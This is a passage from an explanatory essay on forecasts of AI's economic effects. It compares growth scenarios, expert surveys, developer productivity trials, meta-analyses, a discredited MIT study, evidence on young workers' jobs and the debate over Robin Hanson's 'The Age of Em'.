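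*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in the leading models cut the time a task took by 8 percent. Extending that trend for ten years gives a productivity gain of 175 percent on the affected tasks. Multiplying that gain by Acemoglu's figures for exposure (19.9 percent) and labour (57 percent) gives an increase in output of about 20 percent.

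This calculation leaves out Acemoglu's 23 percent, which amounts to assuming that firms use AI wherever it can help. It also applies a formula for small changes to a very large one, since getting 175 percent more done per hour means costs fall by 64 percent. Without the approximation, and holding wages and the price of capital fixed, the same inputs give a productivity gain of about 10 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, 12 percent at 1 and 20 percent at 2. The headline figure is therefore right only if the elasticity is about 2, and many models of automation use a much lower number.

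### Three scenarios for 2030

The September 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues starts with the same arithmetic as Acemoglu's and adds wages, investment and unemployment. It applies the task-based method to single pieces of work, such as one contract review. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so AI can do only cognitive work in it. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5.

In their substantial scenario, labour earns 60 percent of income, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks, people use it on 40 percent of those, and each use raises productivity by 57 percent (0.45 in logarithms). TFP therefore rises by about 3 percent (0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45).

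| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inputs for 2030* | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| *Results, compared with no AI* | | | |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
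| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios "are not predictions", and the 2030 inputs are assumptions. Some are better supported than others. They took the range for affected tasks from published ratings of what AI could feasibly do. The modest scenario assumes 50 new tasks for every 100 automated, which matches an estimate for the United States in 1987–2017. In the four decades before that, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones. The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks, which has no precedent in those estimates.

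The modest scenario has the same TFP gain as Acemoglu's calculation, but reaches it by 2030 instead of after ten years. GDP rises at least about twice as much as TFP in every scenario because firms also invest in the additional computers and buildings they need as AI takes over tasks. By 2030, the capital stock is 14 percent larger in the substantial scenario and 56 percent larger in the extreme one. Comparing one economist's TFP figure with another's GDP figure can therefore make them appear to disagree when they don't.

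The average wage combines losses in some occupations with gains in others. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, and pay in all other occupations is 34 percent higher. As in the two-task economy, the elasticity is low, so the work that AI cannot do gains in value. Total labour income hardly changes, and nearly all the extra GDP goes to the owners of capital.

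Whether workers gain on average depends on how fast the economy can add capital. If firms can build data centres quickly, competition between their owners keeps returns down, and the gains from AI go to wages. If building is slow, the owners of scarce machines collect much of the gain. Korinek and colleagues assumed that a 1 percent rise in the return on capital increases the amount of capital by 3 percent. In their extreme scenario, this puts the average wage 9.7 percent above its level without AI. Lowering the 3 percent to 1 percent puts the wage 9.2 percent below that level, while letting capital grow without limit at an unchanged return puts it 30 percent above. They got the 3 percent figure by halving another team's estimate for the very long run, so whether the model predicts higher or lower pay depends on a number that nobody has measured over such a short period.

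Predicted unemployment depends on a similar choice, how quickly pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed if each year their pay closes half the gap to the level at which everyone would have a job. If pay adjusts at once, only 2.6 percent are unemployed, but their wages fall by 42 percent. If pay barely adjusts, unemployment in the group reaches 24 percent and wages fall little. The damage to these workers is large in all three cases, but the speed of adjustment determines whether it comes as lost jobs or lower pay.

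The model also omits recessions, financial crises and falling demand. If nearly a fifth of office workers had lost their jobs, the economy would probably suffer at least one of these, so the extreme scenario's 32 percent may be too high even if its inputs are right.

### Letting AI speed up research

None of these calculations produces a lasting acceleration in growth. In each, AI makes a set of tasks cheaper, output rises to a higher level, and growth returns to its normal rate. The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but set aside the most important one, its effect on research and development.

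Korinek and colleagues do include research, and find that it adds very little by 2030. In their model, research receives a set share of GDP, so if AI raises GDP by 5 percent, the research budget also rises by 5 percent, and technology that would have improved by 1.00 percent a year improves by at most 1.05 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. This small effect is mostly a result of how they set up the model, which doesn't let new ideas improve AI itself. They say the model therefore cannot produce explosive growth and probably understates the effect.

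Models of explosive growth add the missing route. In the standard theory, ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Korinek and colleagues' figure, from earlier research on the United States, is that each 1 percent improvement in technology raises the research effort needed to keep up the pace by 3.1 percent:

growth of technology = constant × research effort ÷ technology^3.1

When people do the research, research effort can grow only as fast as society trains and pays researchers, which keeps growth steady. If AI does the research, effort can grow with the number and quality of computers, both of which improve with technology. Under the formula, progress accelerates if a 1 percent improvement in technology leads to more than 3.1 percent more research effort, and the feedback loop fades out if it leads to less.

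Several gains can add up toward the threshold of 3.1. Better technology could make chips cheaper, make AI programs more efficient and raise the output available for buying more of both. If AI also replaces workers throughout the rest of the economy, output no longer depends on the size of the workforce, and machines can produce more machines. In the model, growth may then accelerate without limit. Suppose technology initially grows at 2 percent a year, and its growth rate doubles whenever technology doubles. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that about 6, and after 50 years the equation gives an infinite level of technology. No real economy could do this, so the equation must fail before then, but we can't tell from the equation when that would happen.

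Bottlenecks are the main reason to doubt that the loop would get far. Aghion and Bunel point out that AI may propose millions of new materials, but somebody still has to test them in a laboratory. If thinking and experimenting have an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred times as much thinking only doubles research output, just as with office work and repairs. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts recent models in which such "weak links" hold growth back with one by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. These results are compatible, because a weak link slows growth only until machines can do it, and the models differ mainly in how long that takes. Korinek co-wrote both Davidson's model and the 2026 scenarios, which is some evidence that they study different cases rather than represent rival schools.

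Other obstacles lie outside the equations. Power stations, chip factories and data centres take years to build, and governments may restrict what AI systems can do. Karger and colleagues cite a review of the arguments by Erdil and Besiroglu, who weighed such constraints and gave explosive growth about even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. That is a considered judgement, not the output of a model. (A separate argument for explosive growth extends curves fitted to estimates of output since ancient times.)

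### What economists and AI experts expect

The survey by Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of about eight hours on it, and the experts received $100 an hour. Even so, only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited (3 percent) completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers for experience and region made little difference, though it can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who took part.

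Respondents first gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a good assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is at least as cheap and reliable. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. They then forecast the economy, both overall and assuming each scenario came true. The table shows median forecasts of yearly GDP growth.

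| | Overall, 2025–29 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | If AI progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups disagree less than the public debate suggests. Economists expect AI to become much more capable, but their overall forecasts keep growth near its recent trend. If progress is rapid, they expect faster growth and a fall from about 62 to 55 percent by 2050 in the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. These changes would be large but have precedents in American history. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall to AI. Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by slow adoption, citing the decades that electricity, cars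 and personal computers took to affect productivity. Many also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs, so the disagreement among respondents resembles the split between models with and without a research loop.

The economists' position is at least consistent for 2030. They expect TFP to grow by 2 percent a year if progress is rapid. Korinek and colleagues assume 1 percent a year without AI, so after five years TFP would be about 5 percent higher than it would be without AI. At the extreme scenario's gain per task, AI would have to be doing about 10 percent of all tasks by 2030 to produce that difference. Organisations could easily be that slow to adopt AI, even if it could already do far more. Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for 2050, because computers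 took 20 years to adopt and electricity took 40, according to AI Frontiers, and AI may be able to do some of the work of installing itself.

Economists were also unsure of these numbers. The median economist's 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress was 1 to 7 percent a year. An economy doubles in about 70 years at 1 percent growth and about 10 years at 7 percent.

Forecasts may depend as much on how researchers ask as on whom they ask. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults which tasks AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save, rather than how fast the economy will grow. Fed into the model, the typical respondent's answers imply that GDP will be 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. That means average growth of nearly 4 percent a year over the five years to 2030, compared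 with the 2.4 percent that members of the public gave in a separate survey when asked to forecast growth directly. The surveys had different respondents and took place months apart, during which AI improved. Still, a gap this large suggests either that people do not connect their beliefs about AI with their beliefs about the economy, or that the model overestimates how much growth a given amount of AI would produce.

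### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

Tom Cunningham's table *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) compares the published estimates. He argued that forecasters largely agree on the economics but disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues designed their survey partly to test this claim, and found that for the long run, forecasters disagree more about the economics than about AI's capabilities.

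Their method separates disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is from disagreement about how it would affect growth. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 14 percent chance, but in that case one expects growth of 3 percent and the other 8 percent. Their overall forecasts will differ by 0.14 × 5, or 0.7 percentage points, entirely because they disagree about the economic effects. Now suppose two others agree that rapid progress would add 5 points to growth, but one gives it a 5 percent chance and the other 40 percent. Their forecasts will differ by 0.35 × 5, or 1.75 points, entirely because they disagree about AI progress. Among the actual experts, disagreement about the economic effects accounted for more of the variation in forecasts.

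This finding is fairly weak evidence that experts disagree about how an economy responds to a given amount of AI in use. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two people who both assume rapid progress to 2030 can still disagree about how AI will develop over the following twenty years, and the method would count this as a disagreement about economic effects. The scenarios also describe only what AI can do, so the method would count different views about regulation and adoption as economic too.

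Published models do differ in their assumptions about AI itself. The direct productivity gain is twenty times larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one. The number of tasks AI can affect contributes a factor of 2.5, the gain per task a factor of 2.7, and adoption a factor of 3. Cunningham's explanation fits the first two factors, which together account for considerably more of the increase than adoption does.

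### What data could settle soon

Adoption is the most promising candidate. Korinek and colleagues say that researchers can potentially measure each of their inputs, and that almost all of the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027. On their curves, AI was doing 1.4 percent of all tasks in mid-2026. By the start of 2028 it would be doing about 2 percent in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one, differences that a good survey could detect.

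Current surveys are a poor measure of how many tasks are done with AI, because they mostly ask firms whether they use it at all. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms did. Korinek and colleagues had to judge how to convert such figures into a share of tasks, and settled on 10 percent of the tasks that AI can affect. An error of a factor of two could make a modest future look like a substantial one. The productivity gain per task is even less certain. Field trials suggest about 35 to 57 percent, while an estimate based on conversations with Anthropic's Claude implies that people get nearly five times as much done. Larger trials in ordinary workplaces could narrow this range within a year or two.

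AI Frontiers proposes several further tests, including whether AI spreads from technology and finance into heavily regulated work such as health care. If adoption stalls there but continues elsewhere, licensing and liability are probably the cause. This is a good test because the data exist and the two sides expect different results.

A proposed test using wages is less decisive. AI Frontiers suggests that Acemoglu is right if copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep their value. But pay also falls for office workers and rises for tradespeople in the extreme scenario, where GDP grows by 15 percent a year. The pay of nurses and teachers would be more informative, since Korinek and colleagues count both as cognitive workers whose tasks AI could do.

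The research loop will take longer to assess. Evidence for it would be discoveries starting to grow with computing power instead of with the number of scientists. In May 2026, AI Frontiers reported no upturn in patents per researcher or in the speed of drug approvals, but both lag the original discovery by years. Research that needs no laboratory, such as mathematics or software, should give earlier evidence, although success there would not show that AI can overcome the bottlenecks in biology or materials science.

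Data cannot settle the value of the elasticity of substitution soon. Korinek and colleagues' 0.5 is based on an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates fall on both sides of 1, the value that separates an economy with a ceiling from one without. More studies of ordinary price changes would help pin down today's value, but they would not show whether it stays the same when some tasks become a hundred times cheaper. By the time anyone can observe that, the growth that economists are trying to forecast will already have happened or not.

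## How reliable is the evidence on what AI has done so far?

Forecasters estimating how much AI will raise output usually start from trials in which people do some work with AI and some without it. The size of the measured gain varies between trials, and some find no gain. Evidence on employment is less direct, because nobody can randomly assign AI to half of an economy.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

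In many early trials, programmers did a small artificial task. The 56 percent gain that Aghion and Bunel averaged into their estimate comes from a trial in which programmers wrote a very basic web server. Most programming is very different, and the AI models' training data probably included many similar programs. Other studies measured real work, but by lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise both without more work getting done, because its code may be wordier or people may split one change into several.

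*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR that avoided both problems. The researchers paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to do their normal work on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

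Developers in the trial took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

The trial rules out a large speed-up much more firmly than it establishes a slowdown. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in completion time is 2 to 39 percent, which only just excludes zero, but the developers' forecast is more than five standard errors from the result. The estimate of 19 percent also depends on an adjustment to the raw difference of 34 percent, which Becker and colleagues reduced because the developers' advance estimates suggested that the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder.

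Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, the projects averaged over a million lines of code, and AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, and the developers, who accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, were too optimistic about when it would help. These explanations are tentative because 246 tasks are too few to divide into many subgroups. But they suggest that someone starting a small new project might have worked much faster with the same tools, and Becker and colleagues warned readers not to generalise.

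### Why the follow-up could not give a clear answer

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18 percent (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new developers' time by 4 percent (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considered the data too unreliable to measure the effect. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) corrects some people who shared the results as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost.

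The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without it, and METR probably made this worse by cutting the pay to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25 percent overall. If the developer leaves three of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 14 percent. The estimate falls further if the developers who gain most from AI don't take part.

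METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower than the true speed-up. It is harder to tell whether some other problems raise or lower the estimates. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. Some developers also chose different tasks because AI was good at them, and saving ten hours on a task is worth less than ten hours if nobody would have done it by hand.

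Although both new intervals include zero, there is some evidence that AI had become more useful. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that a swing from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster would happen only about 2 percent of the time if nothing had changed. The calculation treats the two groups as independent samples, although the ten returning developers were also in the first trial. The improvement is likely to be real, since the missing developers and tasks probably hid part of it, but its size is unknown.

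The second experiment does not show that the first was wrong, because the tools changed between them. In spring 2025, developers mostly used AI through an assistant inside a code editor, but over the year they increasingly handed whole tasks to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker and colleagues had thought a significant speed-up might come soon. In early tests, agents often got the core of a task right but left out documentation and tests. A drug trial stays useful for decades because the drug stays the same, but AI companies replace their products every few months, so even a careful trial of AI can be out of date within a year.

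Better AI also makes the next trial harder, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none. The second design would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would probably drive away even more of them, and it has less statistical power. Giving everyone the same tasks would also help, but it would lose the realism that made the first trial valuable.

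### What the trials show when pooled

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, collected 45 studies of people using generative AI for work such as coding, customer support and legal analysis. Twenty reported a percentage gain in their abstracts, averaging 33 percent. Coupé and Wu then averaged all 1,161 estimates they could express as percentages, giving more weight to the precise ones and adjusting for many coming from the same study. This average was 16.7 percent, so someone who reads only the abstracts would expect about twice the gain.

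Coupé and Wu also tested for publication bias, which would make imprecise studies report larger gains than precise ones. They found that reported gains were about 1.5 points larger for each additional percentage point of standard error. At that rate, a study with a standard error of 10 points would typically report a gain of 22.5 percent, while a perfectly precise study would report 7.4 percent.

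Another version of the correction uses the square of the standard error, which in effect assumes that fairly precise studies have almost no bias. It leaves the average at 16.7 percent. Coupé and Wu prefer this version, following a common rule for cases where the first version still finds an effect, because the first version tends to overcorrect when the effect is real. But the first version scores better on the measure of fit that they used to choose their weighting method. They are therefore too confident in concluding that publication bias is not a major factor, and a gain of between 7 and 17 percent is a fairer reading.

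Replacing Acemoglu's 27 percent with this range would lower his estimate of AI's ten-year effect on productivity from 0.7 percent to between 0.2 and 0.4 percent, if AI stayed as it was in those early studies.

The productivity gain on a task is also larger than the gain over a working week. If someone uses AI for a fifth of their work and becomes 17 percent more productive at it, they save about 3 percent of their hours. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a review by the International Labour Organization, describes similar savings, with workers in several countries reporting that they saved a few percent of their hours. These self-reports may be unreliable, though, since the developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

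How much AI raises programmers' measured productivity seems to depend heavily on where it is studied. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not statistically distinguishable from zero. A forecaster predicting AI's effect in companies should therefore give laboratory results little weight.

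Imprecise studies again found larger effects. A correction that estimates and fills in missing studies added none. Maier and colleagues suggest that the pattern may come from real differences between studies rather than unpublished failures. That is plausible if the less precise studies were mostly laboratory experiments with easy tasks, but the correction for missing studies works poorly when studies differ as much as these do.

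Maier and colleagues found that the pooled gain did not grow as they added newer studies, up to 2025, although AI models improved greatly. They think this suggests that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. But the average would also have stayed flat if researchers moved from laboratories to harder, more realistic settings as the models improved. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* compared models of different ages and found that newer ones saved people more time.

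### The MIT study of materials scientists

Statistical corrections for missing studies don't help when a study's data may not be genuine. In November 2024 a PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. The paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44 percent more new materials, filed 39 percent more patents and generated 17 percent more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. This seemed to be direct evidence from a working laboratory that AI can speed up research, as models of explosive growth assume. *Nature* covered the paper, leading economists praised it, and its author submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a top economics journal.

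Someone with a background in materials science then noticed problems and took them to Acemoglu. Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists who are both thanked in a footnote to the paper, reported their concerns to the university, which held a confidential review in early 2025. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), published on 16 May, states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking out because the paper was influencing projections of AI's effects on science even without formal publication. Privacy law prevents MIT from disclosing the review's outcome, so the public does not know whether any part of the experiment took place.

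The paper itself contained warning signs. It dated the experiment to before its author had started the PhD, and it is odd that a large company would share its results with someone at that stage. It described one AI tool designing materials as different as ceramics and polymers. Nearly every measure of success was also clearly positive, which is unusual even when an effect is real. If ten independent tests each have 80 percent power, all ten will be significant only about 11 percent of the time.

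Rerunning the analysis would probably not have exposed the problem, because an outsider with a false dataset can still reproduce the published numbers exactly, and other reasonable analyses may well agree. Replicating the study at another company would have taken years, but asking where the data came from would have been much quicker. Before praising or circulating the paper, someone could have asked to see the agreement with the company and spoken to a person there who had worked on the experiment. The company could still have stayed anonymous in print. An early reading by a materials scientist would also have helped, since economists are poorly placed to judge whether such a tool could exist.

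### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

The payroll study of young workers also uses confidential company data, but from a named company, ADP. In the first version, from August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations at 13 percent, and that November raised the estimate to 16 percent. With data to June 2026, they put it at 19 percent and found no widespread job losses across the economy. The gap has grown steadily, so the first result is unlikely to have been a blip. But the three versions are not independent tests, because any peculiarity of the firms that use ADP would affect them all.

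Other researchers have used different data. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) checks the pattern in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which now has data up to 2026, ranks occupations by how much their exposure has grown as AI has improved. According to Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns*, Humlum and Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) studies firms across Europe.

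| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Americans aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | 19% gap in employment |
| *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* | The same gap for young workers, minus the gap for older workers | About 12% |
| *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* | Workers under 30 in early 2023 and early 2026 | Down 9% in the occupations where exposure grew most, up 3% where it grew least |
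| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers with and without AI chatbots | Almost no change in pay or hours |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | European firms that have and have not adopted AI | Labour productivity up 4%, no fall in employment |

The American studies agree that young workers in exposed occupations have done worse than others, but they disagree on whether fewer of them are employed than before. In the household survey, the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed. A 12 percent gap could still arise if, for example, young people's employment stayed flat in exposed jobs and grew by 8 percent in other jobs, while older workers' employment grew by 5 percent in exposed jobs and 1 percent in others. Growth in exposed jobs would then be 8 points behind growth in other jobs for young workers and 4 points ahead for older workers, a difference of 12 points.

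*Advancing AI Capabilities* does find an absolute fall, but it includes workers up to age 29, measures exposure differently and starts in early 2023, soon after a hiring boom. The largest fall it finds, about 15 percent, is among young workers without a bachelor's degree, although most public concern has been about graduates.

The studies also differ on pay. In the payroll data, employment changed far more than pay did. But *Graduating into Disruption*, the Census Bureau paper, reports that initial earnings of the most exposed new graduates fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Both results can be correct, because a payroll study of an occupation measures pay only in that occupation, while the Census study follows graduates into whatever jobs they take. If a computer science graduate takes a job in a shop, programmers' pay does not change, but the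 graduate earns less.

Whether AI caused the gap is harder to establish. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for anything that affects all of a firm's workers equally, but a firm short of money may cut junior programmers and keep its junior salespeople. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady, but this doesn't settle whether AI was the cause, because any hiring freeze hurts first-time job seekers most.

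*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* made the same comparison for earlier episodes and found that employment in exposed jobs had fallen for both age groups. This time it has not fallen for older workers, which gives some support to AI as a cause. The timing of AI's effects is easier to see in freelance markets, where clients can stop hiring at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2 percent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. Higher interest rates would not easily explain this difference. But freelancers are a small part of the workforce, and employers may be slower to replace staff.

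The Danish finding of almost no effect is consistent with a fall in employment among young Americans. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 2 percent of all employment, a 19 percent fall would reduce the total by only 0.4 percent, which a national study could easily miss. For the same reason, we can learn little from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, described by TechForge (2026), in which over 90 percent of firms reported no change in headcount from AI. The Danish working paper also came out in 2025, before the more capable agents of 2026.

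A more serious challenge is that the early-career decline in Denmark is only weakly linked to firms' adoption of AI. If AI were replacing junior staff, firms that use it should have cut back more than others, as they apparently did in the United States. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* cites work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior hiring slowed inside firms that adopted AI. Both comparisons could mislead. A Danish firm that has not adopted AI can still lose work because its customers now use a chatbot, which would hide an effect of AI. The American firms that adopted AI may also be the ones that hired most during the pandemic, so their hiring might have slowed anyway.

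### The missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that 1.5 million white-collar jobs are missing. It subtracts the actual number of jobs, about 31.9 million, from the 33.4 million implied by the 2005–19 growth path. The gap is 4.5 percent after about seven years of extending the trend. It would disappear if the underlying growth rate had been about 0.65 percentage points a year lower than in 2005–19 for reasons unrelated to AI. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast these jobs would have grown without AI, which nobody can observe.

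The timing also counts against AI as the main explanation. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. ChatGPT was five months old in April 2023, and few employers could have reorganised their offices around it by then. AI may well have prolonged a decline that began for other reasons. The researchers observe that the missing workers were never hired, as opposed to laid off, but either AI or other causes could explain that.

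Their figures on job advertisements are more informative because they compare industries. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed. (If entry-level jobs normally make up 20 percent of an industry's postings, a fall of 8 percent takes them to 18.4 percent.) The average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so part of the fall may be a return to normal. That boom was especially strong in technology, one of the heaviest users of AI, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of AI from the end of the boom.

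## Do theories built for people and firms still hold for advanced AI?

In the trials and payroll studies, AI is a tool that somebody uses. Forecasts of more advanced AI also have to cover systems that might manage a firm, own property or do a person's shopping. Economists developed their theories to explain how people and companies do these things, so a theory that passed every earlier test can still fail when AI does them instead.

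### A society of copied minds

*The Age of Em*, a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson, applies standard social science to a society of brain emulations, or "ems". Hanson tells the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that an em would be made by moving the software of a particular human brain onto new computer hardware. Ems could think 1,000 times faster than people, and owners could copy them cheaply. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects the ems to be copies of only a few hundred humans, perhaps a thousand. He concludes that wages would fall to near subsistence, cities would grow much larger and the economy would double every month, while biological humans lived on their investments.

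In *Social Science Critics*, Hanson observes that many critics of his book on ems (emulated human brains) accept its forecasts from physics or computer science and object only to the social science. He replies that economic models already describe agents unlike us, who are selfish and perfectly rational and never forget anything. If such models can explain real people in very different countries and centuries, he argues, they can plausibly explain ems, who are much more like us than those agents are.

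This is a good argument for the most abstract parts of economics. Prices rise when buyers want more than sellers offer, almost whatever the buyers are like. The argument is weaker for findings about friendship, religion or personality, which depend on human psychology. One reader of Hanson's blog expected economics to describe extraterrestrials but didn't expect them to form couples or enjoy human leisure. Another critic, J Storrs Hall, pointed out that Hanson assumes engineers can copy brains but not redesign them, which is the one case in which the research on humans still applies. Hanson replied that the brain is a large, tangled system that nobody designed to be easy to modify. That may be true of brains, but it gives little reason to apply the research on humans to AI systems that engineers train from scratch and replace every few months.

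Some of Hanson's readers criticised the research he used, because much of psychology describes people from rich Western countries and many findings have not replicated. Hanson answered that a result can generalise well even if some researchers on the topic are sloppy, that he had relied on the more careful work, and that he had flagged his weak guesses. One such guess was that lesbian women might be overrepresented among ems, based on a finding that they earn more.

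But his method is unusually sensitive to exaggerated findings. Suppose owners copy only the most productive person in ten million, who would be about 5.2 standard deviations above average if productivity follows a bell curve. A trait that has a correlation of 0.25 with productivity would then be about 1.3 standard deviations higher in ems than in people. If the true correlation is 0.10, the difference is only about 0.5. In the studies Tyner and colleagues compared, the median correlation was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications. Replication problems could therefore change the picture of em society considerably, even if most of the traits differ in the predicted direction.

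### Which people would be copied?

Writing for Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan accepted the technology for the sake of argument but rejected most of Hanson's conclusions. He thought owners would copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning docile workaholics with hardly any private life, and treat the copies as slaves. If so, facts about ordinary workers would be a poor guide to the copies. Caplan added that there is "absolutely no simple standard academic theory" of which people owners would copy, and estimated that at least 90 percent of the book's details were wrong.

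Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and after doing so in *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan lowered the estimate to 80 percent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the 23 passages as misreadings or quibbles. Caplan disputed 12 of the other 19, or 63 percent. Six of those disputes came from the assumption that ems would be robot-like, and without them the share would be about 31 percent. These figures reflect one economist's opinion of another's claims, so they don't measure accuracy. They do show that Caplan overstated how much depends on the choice of people, since he accepted seven claims even with docile ems in mind.

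Hanson replied that the most productive people he knew were not remotely robot-like, and that dozens of articles on productivity did not suggest otherwise. But the workers in those articles could quit. Caplan argues on Econlib that an owner could make a few dozen copies of a worker, threaten them to find out what they can achieve, and then hold every other copy to that standard. No employer has ever had that power, so studies of modern workplaces can't show how well it would work. The history of slavery is a closer comparison. Hanson read up on it and still found no reason to expect all ems to be slaves, although *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) calls some statements in his summary "simply wrong". The dispute seems to depend more on what the law would let owners do than on economics.

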